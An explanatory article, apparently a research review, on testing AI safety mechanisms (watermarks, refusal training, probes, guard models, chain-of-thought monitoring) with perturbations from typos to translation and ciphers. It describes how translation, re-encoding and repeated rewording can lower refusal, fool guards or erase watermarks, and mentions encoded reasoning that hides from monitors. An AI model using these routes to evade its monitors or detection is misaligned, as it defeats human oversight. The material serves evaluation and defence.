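# Local and global perturbations as a way to stress-test AI safety mechanisms

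## What are local and global perturbations, and which safety mechanisms do they test?

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, made to test whether a system's behaviour changes too. For language models the input is text, and many of the most useful tests change the wording but keep the meaning. A spam filter fails such a test if it blocks "free money" but lets "fr3e money" through, because any reader would see the same offer in both. Researchers run similar tests on AI safety mechanisms, such as the training that makes a chatbot decline dangerous requests and the hidden marks that identify machine-written text.

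These changes vary widely in size. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. A *local perturbation*, such as a typo or a synonym, leaves most of a text's tokens unchanged. A *global perturbation* rewrites the text so that nearly every token changes but the meaning, ideally, stays the same. Translation is the standard example. This distinction is a convenient way to organize findings from separate lines of research, but it is not an established theory, and some edits fit neither category well.

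### From a typo to a cipher

The table below shows seven changes to the harmless sentence "The museum closes early on Mondays because the staff clean the main hall," and how many of its 13 words and 12 pairs of neighbouring words remain after each. The counts ignore capitals and punctuation and use words as a stand-in for tokens. The rewrites are illustrations, and a real translation program might choose other words.

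| Change | Result | Words kept (of 13) | Pairs kept (of 12) | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | The musuem closes early on Mondays… | 12 | 10 | Word order, language, script, meaning |
| Synonym | The museum shuts early on Mondays… | 12 | 10 | Word order, language, script, meaning |
| Reordered clause | Because the staff clean the main hall, the museum closes early on Mondays. | 13 | 11 | Words, language, script, meaning |
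| Back-translation (into another language and back) | The museum closes early on Mondays because staff are cleaning the great hall. | 10 | 6 | Language, script, most of the word order, roughly the meaning |
| Paraphrase | On Mondays the museum shuts ahead of its usual time so that workers can clean the main hall. | 8 | 5 | Language, script, meaning |
| Translation | Le musée ferme tôt le lundi parce que le personnel nettoie la salle principale. | 0 | 0 | Meaning; for French, also the script and much of the word order |
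| Re-encoding | Gur zhfrhz pybfrf rneyl ba Zbaqnlf… | 0 | 0 | Word order, and the meaning for anyone who knows the rule |

A typo changes slightly more of a model's input than a word count suggests. A common word such as "museum" is often a single token, but its misspelling splits into several rarer ones. Tran's (2026) *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 text perturbations with software to apply them, lists this splitting as the main way typos can affect a model. A typo still leaves the rest of the sentence intact, whereas translation normally preserves only names, numerals and punctuation. The cipher in the last row moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so the English is fully recoverable even though none of its words appear in the enciphered text.

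Paraphrase, a rewording in the same language, falls between the two ends because people and models rarely avoid every phrase of the passage they are rewording. In the example, "clean the main hall" stays intact. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) observes that paraphrases are likely to keep some n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) and sometimes longer fragments. Even a single reused long word can preserve an n-gram, since it may consist of several tokens. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) similarly reasons that paraphrase and back-translation both keep some of the original n-grams, and that switching languages leaves fewer of them.

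The middle rows have no strict order. *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for text watermarks, notes that translating a text into French or Russian and back changes it less than the benchmark's paraphrasing models do, so the table puts back-translation above paraphrase. A light paraphrase, or back-translation through a more distant language, could easily reverse that order.

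Other edits do not fit on a single scale from local to global. Tran's catalogue includes swaps of ordinary letters for full-width or look-alike characters, which change almost all the tokens the model receives but leave the text looking practically the same to a reader. Code-switching puts only a few words of a sentence into another language, so most tokens stay the same, but the ones that change may be the ones that matter. Transliteration writes out the sound of a translated sentence in a different script. Vocabulary and grammar can also change separately. *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes rewrites that change only the syntax, only the vocabulary, both, or the language.

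### Two measures of size, and what they miss

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, usually divided by length to give a figure between 0 and 1. The other common measure is the share of word sequences that two texts have in common, like the pairs in the table. The two measures can give very different results. Moving the "because" clause to the front of the museum sentence takes 12 word edits out of a possible 13, but keeps almost all of the word pairs. Which measure matters depends on what the mechanism under test responds to. Some studies use neither and set the amount of change in advance. For example, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) alters 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the characters or words, and uses back-translation as its sentence-level change.

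Neither measure tracks meaning. Changing "after" to "before" in "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" produces a different question, while the museum sentence keeps its meaning in French despite sharing no words with the original. Tran compared edit distance with a language model's verdicts on whether each perturbed text still meant the same. The median edit distance ranged from 0.13 for character edits to 0.52 for rewrites by a model, and edit distance had a correlation of −0.37 with the verdicts. Tran calls the two nearly independent, which slightly understates the correlation, and the texts came from only six originals. Still, the result agrees with the examples that a large change of form need not be a large change of meaning. A person or another model therefore needs to check separately whether the meaning survived.

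### Where the idea comes from

The word "perturbation" came to this field from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that a deliberately chosen, imperceptible change to an image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. They called these altered images adversarial examples. Researchers later defined them using a norm, a measure of the distance between two inputs, such as the largest change to any one pixel. The distance between the original x and the altered x̃ must stay below a small bound ε. Theoretical work still usually defines them this way. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as an input with a very small ‖x − x̃‖ that makes the model give the wrong output.

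Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that real attackers are not restricted to small-norm changes. Well over fifty papers on defences had adopted that rule, but the team could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker needed a change nobody could see. Their best counterexample is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will put up with it because they want to see the match. The norm is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

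Gilmer and colleagues proposed sorting attacks by what the attacker must preserve. In the strictest category, the altered input must be indistinguishable from the original. A *content-preserving* attacker can change anything about a given input except its content. A *content-constrained* attacker, such as a spammer, can build any input from scratch as long as it delivers the payload. The last two categories fit text well. A student who translates a machine-written essay to hide its origin is content-preserving, because the content of that particular essay has to survive. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot is content-constrained and can try the request in English, Zulu and a cipher until one version gets through.

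The form of the test comes from software engineering, where often nobody knows the correct output of a program for a given input. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and checking the relation between the two outputs. Suppose a program reports the shortest route from x to y in a large network where every link works both ways. It is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists, but easy to ask the program for the route from y to x. If the two lengths differ, the program has a bug. Matching lengths prove much less, since the program could be wrong in the same way both times.

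*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) carried this over to language models with a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests change a text in a way that should not affect the prediction, and the model fails if its prediction changes. Swapping two neighbouring letters in tweets about airlines changed the predictions of three commercial sentiment analysers in 5.6, 10.2 and 10.4 per cent of cases. In a directional test, the change should affect the prediction, and the model passes if the prediction moves in the right direction, or at least does not move in the wrong one. CheckList also includes small sets of simple examples with known answers. On one of these sets, a model trained to spot duplicate questions failed on 98 per cent of pairs in which one question used "before" and the other "after".

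Any safety mechanism needs to pass tests of both invariance and sensitivity. *Invariance* means giving the same verdict on texts that mean the same, and *sensitivity* means giving a different verdict when the meaning changes in a way that matters. A filter that blocks everything is perfectly invariant, but it is useless because it has no sensitivity. Averages can hide failures of invariance. In a preview of results from a larger study, Tran reports that swapping confusable words such as "their" and "there" barely changed each model's overall accuracy, but around fifty individual answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

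### Another meaning of "local" and "global"

Engineers who prove properties of neural networks mathematically use the same two adjectives for something else. The definitions in Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, are typical:

- A network is *locally robust* at an input x₀ if every input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ receives the same label as x₀.
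- A network is *globally robust* in a region D if, for every two inputs x₁ and x₂ in D with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ, its confidence in each label differs by less than ε.

Both definitions involve small changes to the input. "Global" there means the guarantee holds everywhere in D instead of around one point. Here, a global perturbation is a large change to a single text, such as a translation, so a network could be globally robust in the verifiers' sense and still fail on every translation.

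The global guarantee is much harder to prove, because the proof has to compare two copies of the network over a wide range of inputs. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks of a few dozen. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses definitions of this form and notes that most verification work targets local robustness. However, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of global robustness. Restricting the guarantee to meaningful inputs would help, but *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) points out that there is generally no formal description of them. It is plainly harder still to formally describe "all sentences with the same meaning",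 so the evidence on text comes from tests on samples, not from proofs.

### The five mechanisms

A **text watermark** is a statistical pattern that a model's operator places in generated text to distinguish it from human writing in settings such as phishing, fake news and college essays. In one widely used scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens get a slight preference at each step. The detector uses the key to score how strongly the pattern is present in a finished text, and does not need access to the model. Perturbations that test a watermark are applied after the model has finished writing.

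**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It adds no separate component, so the same model produces either an answer or a refusal. As the model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token at every layer. In *Minionese*, a benchmark of harmful requests in 18 languages, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) describe refusal as a threshold decision in which the model refuses when its activations reach far enough along a particular direction.

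A **probe** is a small classifier that takes in those activations instead of the text and returns a score for some property, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers train it on labelled examples. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at the last token of true and false statements; their simplest version amounts to a logistic regression. Researchers use probes in the hope that a model's internal state contains information that its answers leave out.

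A **guard model** is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe by reading the text. An operator can use one to block requests to a chatbot or replies from it. Researchers also use guard models as judges in experiments, so their robustness affects both deployed systems and experimental results. Ifebi and colleagues used a guard model called WildGuard to decide whether a chatbot had refused. They first translated non-English replies into English because WildGuard is less reliable in other languages.

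In **chain-of-thought monitoring**, a monitor, often another language model, reads the reasoning that many models write before they answer and flags signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a task. This is useful only if the text reflects the reasoning that produces the answer. To test this, an experimenter can perturb the text by rewording or translating it, then let the model continue from the new version. If the model does as well as before, it probably needed only the text's ordinary meaning. If it does worse, the text may contain *encoded reasoning*, which helps the model through conventions beyond the text's ordinary meaning, although a poor translation could also lower performance.

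### Scores and thresholds

Watermark detectors, probes and many guard models give each case a score. Researchers usually use the AUROC (also written AUC or ROC-AUC) to measure how well these scores rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a watermarked text, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Whether a score leads to the right action also depends on the *threshold*, the score above which the detector raises an alarm or the model refuses.

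Suppose three harmful requests score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 1. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A filter that blocks everything above 6 stops two of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Now suppose that translating the requests lowers all six scores by 3. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the filter no longer blocks anything. A study would miss this failure if it reported only AUROC and didn't count blocked requests.

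The threshold also determines the *false-positive rate*, the share of negative cases that are wrongly flagged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report some watermark results at a rate of one false positive in 100,000 texts, while He and colleagues report detection rates at one in ten. A teacher who relies on a detector to accuse students needs a rate much closer to one in 100,000.

### Which steps have researchers tested?

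Most studies test one mechanism against only one or two steps of the scale. He and colleagues observed in 2024 that earlier robustness tests of watermarks had stayed within a single language. Piet and colleagues and *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) both test a "translation" attack, but the text is translated back into English before detection, in the second case from Chinese. A watermark that survives this back-translation may still disappear from a text that stays in Chinese. Research on refusal had nearly the opposite gap, since earlier multilingual benchmarks, according to Ifebi and colleagues, tested ordinary translation and little else. Haller and colleagues are unusual in testing one mechanism, the truth probe, against typos, scrambled word order and full translation.

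Even studies that use the same type of perturbation are hard to compare. Tran points out that teams tend to write their own perturbation software, so "typos" may mean different edits in different papers. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to translate watermarked English into four languages and measured how much of the watermark's strength remained. Haller and colleagues used a dedicated translation model with two languages and measured the AUROC of a probe. Ifebi and colleagues used Google Translate with 18 languages and measured the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answered. Any comparison of watermarks, probes and refusal under translation has to combine separate experiments like these, so we can't tell from small differences in their results which mechanism is more robust.

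## How is a fair test of re-expression designed?

A fair test measures both invariance and sensitivity, so it needs two sets of altered texts, one that keeps the original meaning and one that changes it in a way that matters.

### Invariance and sensitivity

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines two ways a classifier can fail. Let D(x) be the classifier's label for an input x, and O(x) the correct label. An altered input x* shows excessive sensitivity if O(x*) = O(x) but D(x*) ≠ D(x). It shows excessive invariance if O(x*) ≠ O(x) but D(x*) = D(x). A detector that labels every text "safe" never changes its label, so it gets a perfect score on any test made up only of paraphrases and translations, yet it misses every harmful request.

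Real systems can pass for a similar reason. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request and the steps so far. They translated only the request and left everything else identical. Error rates for a guard built on Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change in any of five languages. But when they deleted the request, the guard's verdict also stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons. The guard was not broken, since it was the most accurate in the study, but the steps alone contained everything it needed. The translation test therefore doesn't show how well it reads a request in Amharic.

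Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the effects of both rewording and false claims on a system that describes a model's activations in English. A second component turns each description back into activations, and the closer these are to the real ones, the higher the description scores. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as substituting a description of another conversation did. When a true description was compared with one containing a false claim, such as "copyright" for "trademark", the true one scored higher in only 60.2 per cent of comparisons. The 95% interval includes 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. On average, a false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees and a light, accurate paraphrase increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the score was more sensitive to wording than to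 truth.

Invariance is therefore hard to interpret until we compare it with sensitivity on the same scale. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison for models that rate how well a caption fits an image. If s is the rating, the invariance error is the average of |s(original) − s(paraphrase)|. The sensitivity is the average of s(original) − s(altered), where the altered caption contradicts the original. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) is stricter because it compares worst cases, the largest response to a meaning-preserving edit and the smallest response to a meaning-changing one.

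Improving a model on one half of the test can make it worse on the other. Jacobsen and colleagues found that image classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that turned one handwritten digit into another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) traces the problem to distance measures that don't match human perception. Edit distance doesn't match it either, so anyone who trains a guard model to ignore rewording should retest it on small edits that change the meaning.

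### Checking that the meaning survived

Whether two wordings have the same meaning depends on the task. Demirkiran and Ernstberger treat two instructions as equivalent if a competent assistant would take the same actions on the same objects, in the same order, with the same conditions and permissions. A person or an automated system then has to check each rewrite against that standard.

**Human review** is the obvious choice, but reviewers are scarce for the languages where failures are most likely. In the agent-guard study, a person read all 580 of the English rewrites and German, French and Turkish translations, and repaired one. Nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, so for those languages they relied on two AI judges and back-translation, which caught an Amharic version that had changed "both lunch and dinner" to "lunch or dinner".

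Using **a model as judge** is cheaper. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had two models independently check 285 paraphrased questions for preserved meaning, preserved task constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. It kept the 262 that both models approved on every count. The authors read 50 of these and found no change of meaning.

Judges agree less about translations into rarer languages. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, translated 296 harmful requests to see whether chatbots would fetch a web page to help with them. Two judges accepted 93.9 and 86.5 per cent of the Igbo translations, and a third, with a stricter standard, accepted 74.0 per cent. The team could not find suitable native speakers to settle the disagreement, but they repeated the analysis on the 202 requests that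 all three judges accepted. Fetching rose by 23.3 points from English to Igbo on these requests, compared with 27.5 points on the full set, so bad translations probably explain little of the increase.

A judge that decides whether two texts mean the same thing must itself be tested. Denamganaï's judge called identical texts the same 97.5 per cent of the time and heavily corrupted ones different every time, but those are easy cases. It confirmed a change of meaning in only 48 per cent of the edits meant to falsify one claim. Some of those edits had only swapped in a synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits", so the other 52 per cent includes edits that failed to change the meaning as well as any real changes the judge missed.

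Back-translation lets a researcher check a translation without reading the language, by translating it back into the original one. The usual score is chrF, which compares sequences of one to six characters in the original and the back-translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because chrF compares spelling rather than meaning, it can score a wrong version above an accurate one. If "The museum is not open on Mondays" comes back as "The museum is open on Mondays", the meaning has reversed, but the chrF is about 79. "On Mondays the museum stays closed" is accurate and scores about 54. (These figures ignore capitals, spaces and punctuation.) *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) found that automatic metrics, including a variant of chrF, are generally poor at judging translations that involve negation.

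The return trip can also hide errors. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), reviewing earlier work, explains that a bad translation of an idiom such as "tit for tat" can come back perfect, and that the system translating back may repair a mistake. Text that a system copies without translating also comes back intact, so *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) discards round trips whose middle text is in the wrong language. Even then, over 30 languages, the correlation between round-trip chrF and chrF measured against real translations was only 0.46 for translation out of English and 0.30 for translation into English. The paper concludes that a low round-trip score probably means a poor translation, but that a translation with a high score may still be poor.

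That still makes chrF useful for deciding what to check by hand. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), reviewing the worst-scoring fifth of a deliberately error-prone set of translations from Pali would have caught 67.1 per cent of the major errors. Researchers also use chrF to compare languages. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, point out that their Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts all scored about 68. General translation quality would therefore be unlikely to explain why a probe did much worse in Telugu than in Vietnamese. However, the same model translated in both directions, so the scores can't rule out errors that it made and then reversed.

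### Separating language from noise

Some systems change their verdicts when nothing meaningful has changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured this with a placebo that only added a space at the end of the request and removed double spaces. Under the placebo, the guard gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7 per cent of its verdicts and TS-Guard changed 4.5 per cent. TS-Guard changed 9.3 per cent when the request was in Turkish, so only about 4.8 points are plausibly due to translation. They also ran hosted models three times each, and tested six kinds of English rewording to distinguish a guard's reaction to Turkish from its reaction to new wording.

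### One refusal rate, two causes

Suppose a model gives every request a harmfulness score and refuses when the score is above 2. In English, harmful requests score 4 on average and harmless ones 0. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the English case with two possible effects of translation.

| | English | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
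| Average score, harmful requests | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average score, harmless requests | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0.003% | 16% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| Harmless requests refused once the threshold gives 98% refusal of harmful ones | 2% | 2% | 84% |

The AUROC here is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Case A, translation lowers every score by 2. The distance stays at 4, so the model still ranks requests as well as before, and lowering the threshold to 0 restores its English performance. In Case B, the distance shrinks to 1. Lowering the threshold to 0 would again catch 98 per cent of harmful requests, but the model would also refuse 84 per cent of harmless ones. The model needs a score that better separates harmful from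 harmless requests, perhaps from more training in that language or from translating requests into English first.

A study that translates only harmful prompts would find 50 per cent refusal in both cases, so its results would not show which repair to recommend. The study also needs harmless prompts in the same language and, ideally, the scores themselves.

How researchers calculate the AUROC also matters. Denamganaï notes that averaging AUROCs from separate conversations effectively gives each conversation its own threshold. Averaging across languages does the same for each language. If we pool equal numbers of English and Case A requests, the AUROC falls from 0.998 to about 0.98, because some translated harmful requests score below harmless English ones.

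### Refusal or failure to understand?

A model may also give a harmless answer because it did not understand the request. Nawal and colleagues tested this by asking models to summarize each harmful request in English. Four smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, recovered the goal of 99.2 per cent of the English requests. They recovered 48.4 per cent in Haitian Creole, 44.0 in Swahili, 27.1 in Lao and 10.0 in Igbo.

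In the main experiment, each request came with a web address, and the model could fetch the page before answering. Among requests for which these four models fetched the page, harmful answers fell from 64.3 per cent in English to an average of 52.7 per cent in the four lower-resource languages. The drop seems to come mostly from incomprehension rather than improved safety. Refusals stayed near 25 per cent of answers, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2 to 22.0 per cent. The team also separated the requests by whether the model had understood them, leaving out those about copyrighted text. Harmful answers rose from 67.9 to 71.0 per cent on the requests it understood and fell from 63.8 to 53.7 per cent on the others. The evidence is indirect, since the summaries came from separate runs and another model sorted the answers into refusals and failures, with no human check of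 its labels.

The study also included harmless requests to summarize a page. When the requests were in Igbo rather than English, the smaller models' rate of fetching pages rose from 61.7 to 92.2 per cent for harmful requests and fell from 97.2 to 93.7 per cent for harmless ones. The two rates almost met, as they would in Case B. A simple shift in how readily the models fetch pages would have moved both rates in the same direction.

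### Transferred and retrained probes

A researcher can apply a probe to translated text in two ways. The first is to use a *transferred* probe, as Balani and Panda did when they trained theirs on the activations from 450 English prompts and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. This shows whether a monitor built in English would work on foreign-language requests. The second is to use a *retrained* probe, fitted to labelled examples in the new language, which shows whether the activations still contain usable information about harm.

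If the transferred probe fails and the retrained one works, the information is still there but in a different form, and a developer with labelled data can recover it. If only the threshold is wrong, as in Case A, the developer can keep the old probe and move the threshold. Retraining also risks overfitting. One of the models in this study has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, so a probe trained on 450 prompts can easily separate them using accidental patterns or quirks of the translation. Its score is therefore meaningful only on prompts left out of training.

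### Average and worst rewordings

Most studies report how a mechanism performs on a typical rewording, but an attacker needs only one that works. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which tests guard models, comes closer to measuring this risk by reporting the share of paraphrase sets in which the label varies. If each of ten paraphrases independently has a 5 per cent chance of changing the label, about 40 per cent of sets will contain at least one change. A deliberate search can succeed more often still, because it uses the mechanism's responses to choose the next rewording. Results from ordinary paraphrases therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

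Searching also makes errors in the meaning check matter more. With enough rewordings, some will get past the mechanism only because their meaning changed and the judge missed it, and the search will tend to select those. For an average-case test, researchers can avoid this by choosing the rewordings before they see the mechanism's answers, as *When Protection Overrides Consequences* did. In a worst-case test, a person should read the rewordings that the search selects.

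Averages over prompts can also hide failures. TS-Guard changed 9.3 per cent of its verdicts in Turkish, but these changes were spread very unevenly across prompts. On one request, for a highly rated hotel in Paris, the share of the agent's steps that it blocked rose from 12 per cent to 92 per cent.

### Easy and hard negatives

Every AUROC also depends on which harmless items, or negatives, the researcher includes. *Easy negatives* look unlike harmful requests, while *hard negatives*, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, are worded much like them. Balani and Panda ran an easy version of their test that compared AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They also ran a hard version using XSTest, in which harmful and harmless prompts are worded alike. A classifier that used only prompt length reached an AUROC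 of 0.688 on the easy version but 0.534, close to guessing, on the hard one. The choice of negatives greatly changed their results in low-resource languages.

The choice of alternative descriptions also mattered in Denamganaï's experiment. The true description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat edited versions of itself less reliably, even when the edits made as many as four claims false.

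Easy negatives are still useful for estimating how often a mechanism will interfere with ordinary users, because most harmless requests to a chatbot look nothing like harmful ones. Hard negatives are better for finding out whether the mechanism responds to harm or only to alarming words. But translation can turn a hard negative into an easy one. If the translator translates "kill" as "terminate", the request keeps its meaning but no longer resembles a violent one, so the resemblance also needs checking in each language.

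## Why do text watermarks survive small edits and fade under translation?

A small edit disturbs a watermark's pattern only near the tokens it changes, so a detector can still find the pattern in the rest of the text. Translation usually leaves very little of the pattern for the detector to find. How much is lost depends on the watermark, the language and the detector, and translating the text back can recover much of the signal.

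### How a green-list watermark works

The most widely studied scheme is the *green-list watermark*, often abbreviated KGW, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. The higher the logit, the more likely the token. The watermark changes the logits at every step:

1. A hash function turns a secret key and the preceding token into a number.
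2. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list gets a fixed share of the tokens, γ.
3. The system adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities, and that token determines the next split.

A common setting is δ = 2, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to pick a green or a red token, the chance of green rises from 50 to 88 per cent. But if a red token had a probability of 99.9 per cent, as "Francisco" might after "San", its probability only falls to about 99 per cent. Most of the evidence for the watermark therefore comes from places where several words were plausible.

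With the key and the tokenizer, the detector recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens, g, among the T tokens of the text. Chance alone would make about γT of them green, so the detector calculates how far the count exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In an ordinary text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 150 are green, z is 50/7.1, or about 7.1. If its tokens behave like independent coin tosses, ordinary text would score that high less than once in a trillion times. Researchers often set the threshold at 4, which ordinary text would exceed about once in 30,000 times under the same assumption.

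### What a small edit costs

In this scheme, the evidence lies in pairs of neighbouring tokens, so a token still carries the signal only if both it and the token before it are the ones the model wrote. Replacing "closes" with "shuts" in the museum sentence breaks two pairs, "museum closes" and "closes early". The new pairs are green with probability γ, so on average they add nothing to the excess.

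Suppose someone replaces a random fraction e of the tokens. A pair survives if both of its tokens do, which happens with probability (1 − e)², so z falls to (1 − e)² times its original value. In the example, z drops from 7.1 to 5.7 if 10 per cent of the tokens change, and to 3.5 if 30 per cent do. A score of 3.5 is below the threshold of 4, but a 300-token text with 30 per cent of its tokens changed would score 4.2.

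Other schemes base the split on several preceding tokens, or on none. With h preceding tokens, the surviving share is (1 − e)^(h+1), assuming a change to any of them changes the split.

| Preceding tokens that set the split | z with no edits | z with 10% replaced | z with 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

The scheme in the first row, Unigram, uses the same green list at every position. It withstands edits best, but outsiders can reverse-engineer it more easily, as Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) explain in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*. A longer window hides the pattern better because the same context repeats less often.

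The share of pairs that survive an edit predicts the loss of watermark signal better than edit distance does. If a 200-token text stayed the same length and kept the same share of its pairs as the museum sentence did, its average z-score would be about 2.9 after the paraphrase and 0 after the French translation. It would be about 6.5 after the clause reordering, despite the large edit distance.

### Weakened or erased?

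A low score after translation can mean that the signal is weaker or that it is gone. If a share s of the signal survives, and p is the share of green tokens in the original text, the average score is

z = s(p − γ)√T / √(γ(1 − γ))

The score z grows with the square root of the text's length. If a fifth of the signal survives in the example, z is 1.4 at 200 tokens, which is unremarkable for ordinary text, and 4.5 at 2,000 tokens, which is enough to pass the threshold. If nothing survives, s is zero and the average score stays at zero however long the text is. A test on short texts can't easily distinguish a weak signal from none.

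### How much survives translation?

He et al. ran the first systematic test of text watermarks under translation. They had two models, Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B, write 200-token responses to 500 English prompts with each of three watermarks. These were the green-list scheme; the unbiased watermark, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged on average; and SIR, which ties the signal to meaning. The researchers translated the responses into Chinese, Japanese, French and German and compared each text's watermark score before (S) and after (Ŝ) translation.

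Of the 24 correlations between S and Ŝ, 23 were below 0.3. The relative error (the average of |Ŝ − S|/|S|) would be 100 per cent if every score fell to zero, and it was above 80 per cent in 21 of the 24 cases. For the green-list watermark it averaged 93 per cent with Baichuan and 90 per cent with Llama, so perhaps a tenth of the score remained. Some of that remainder may not come from the watermark, because text in another language can score slightly above or below zero for unrelated reasons.

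Translating into a related language did not help the watermark survive. With Baichuan, the green-list watermark's relative error was 98 per cent for French and 87 per cent for Chinese, even though French shares an alphabet and many words with English. The detector needs matching token sequences, which a few shared words rarely provide. When He and colleagues had Baichuan respond in Chinese and scored English translations, the AUROC was 0.61 for the green-list scheme, 0.54 for the unbiased watermark and 0.67 for SIR.

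*Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested four watermarks on English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. All four were easy to detect before translation. After translation, the green-list scheme's AUROC fell as low as 0.55 (Arabic to English), and Unigram's fell to 0.57 in both directions between English and Arabic. Each figure comes from 100 texts, so a gap of 0.02 between two schemes means little. Unigram's low score also shows that removing the dependence on earlier tokens is not enough for a watermark to survive translation, because the French or Arabic word that replaces a green English word has an unrelated colour.

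A larger experiment found that more of the signal survived. In *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, Mohamed and Gubri (2025) used Google Translate to translate 500 watermarked English texts into 17 languages. The table gives their results for Aya-23-8B, averaged over the languages in each resource tier. Each entry gives the AUROC, then the share of watermarked texts detected at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

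| Method | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.73 / 23% | 0.69 / 19% | 0.67 / 15% |
| Green list with word clusters (X-KGW) | 0.79 / 31% | 0.75 / 26% | 0.74 / 22% |
| SIR with word clusters (X-SIR) | 0.79 / 16% | 0.72 / 13% | 0.69 / 11% |
| Green list with back-translation before detection (STEAM) | 0.98 / 57% | 0.97 / 55% | 0.98 / 59% |

An AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations between watermarked and unwatermarked scores, if both are normally distributed with the same spread. In the 200-token example, that would be about an eighth of the original signal. This is close to the tenth that remained in the 2024 experiment, although the models and translators differed. Both results suggest that translation usually leaves a very weak green-list signal.

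The ranking of the languages again doesn't closely follow their similarity to English. Dutch had the highest AUROC for the plain green list, at 0.77, and Tamil the lowest, at 0.58, but Korean and German tied at 0.73.

A green-list watermark can work very well in text that a model writes directly in a language other than English, such as French. The damage from translation comes from changing the language after the watermark is in place. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested six schemes on text that models generated directly in 11 languages. With three base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, the green-list watermark's AUROC was at least 0.987 in every language.

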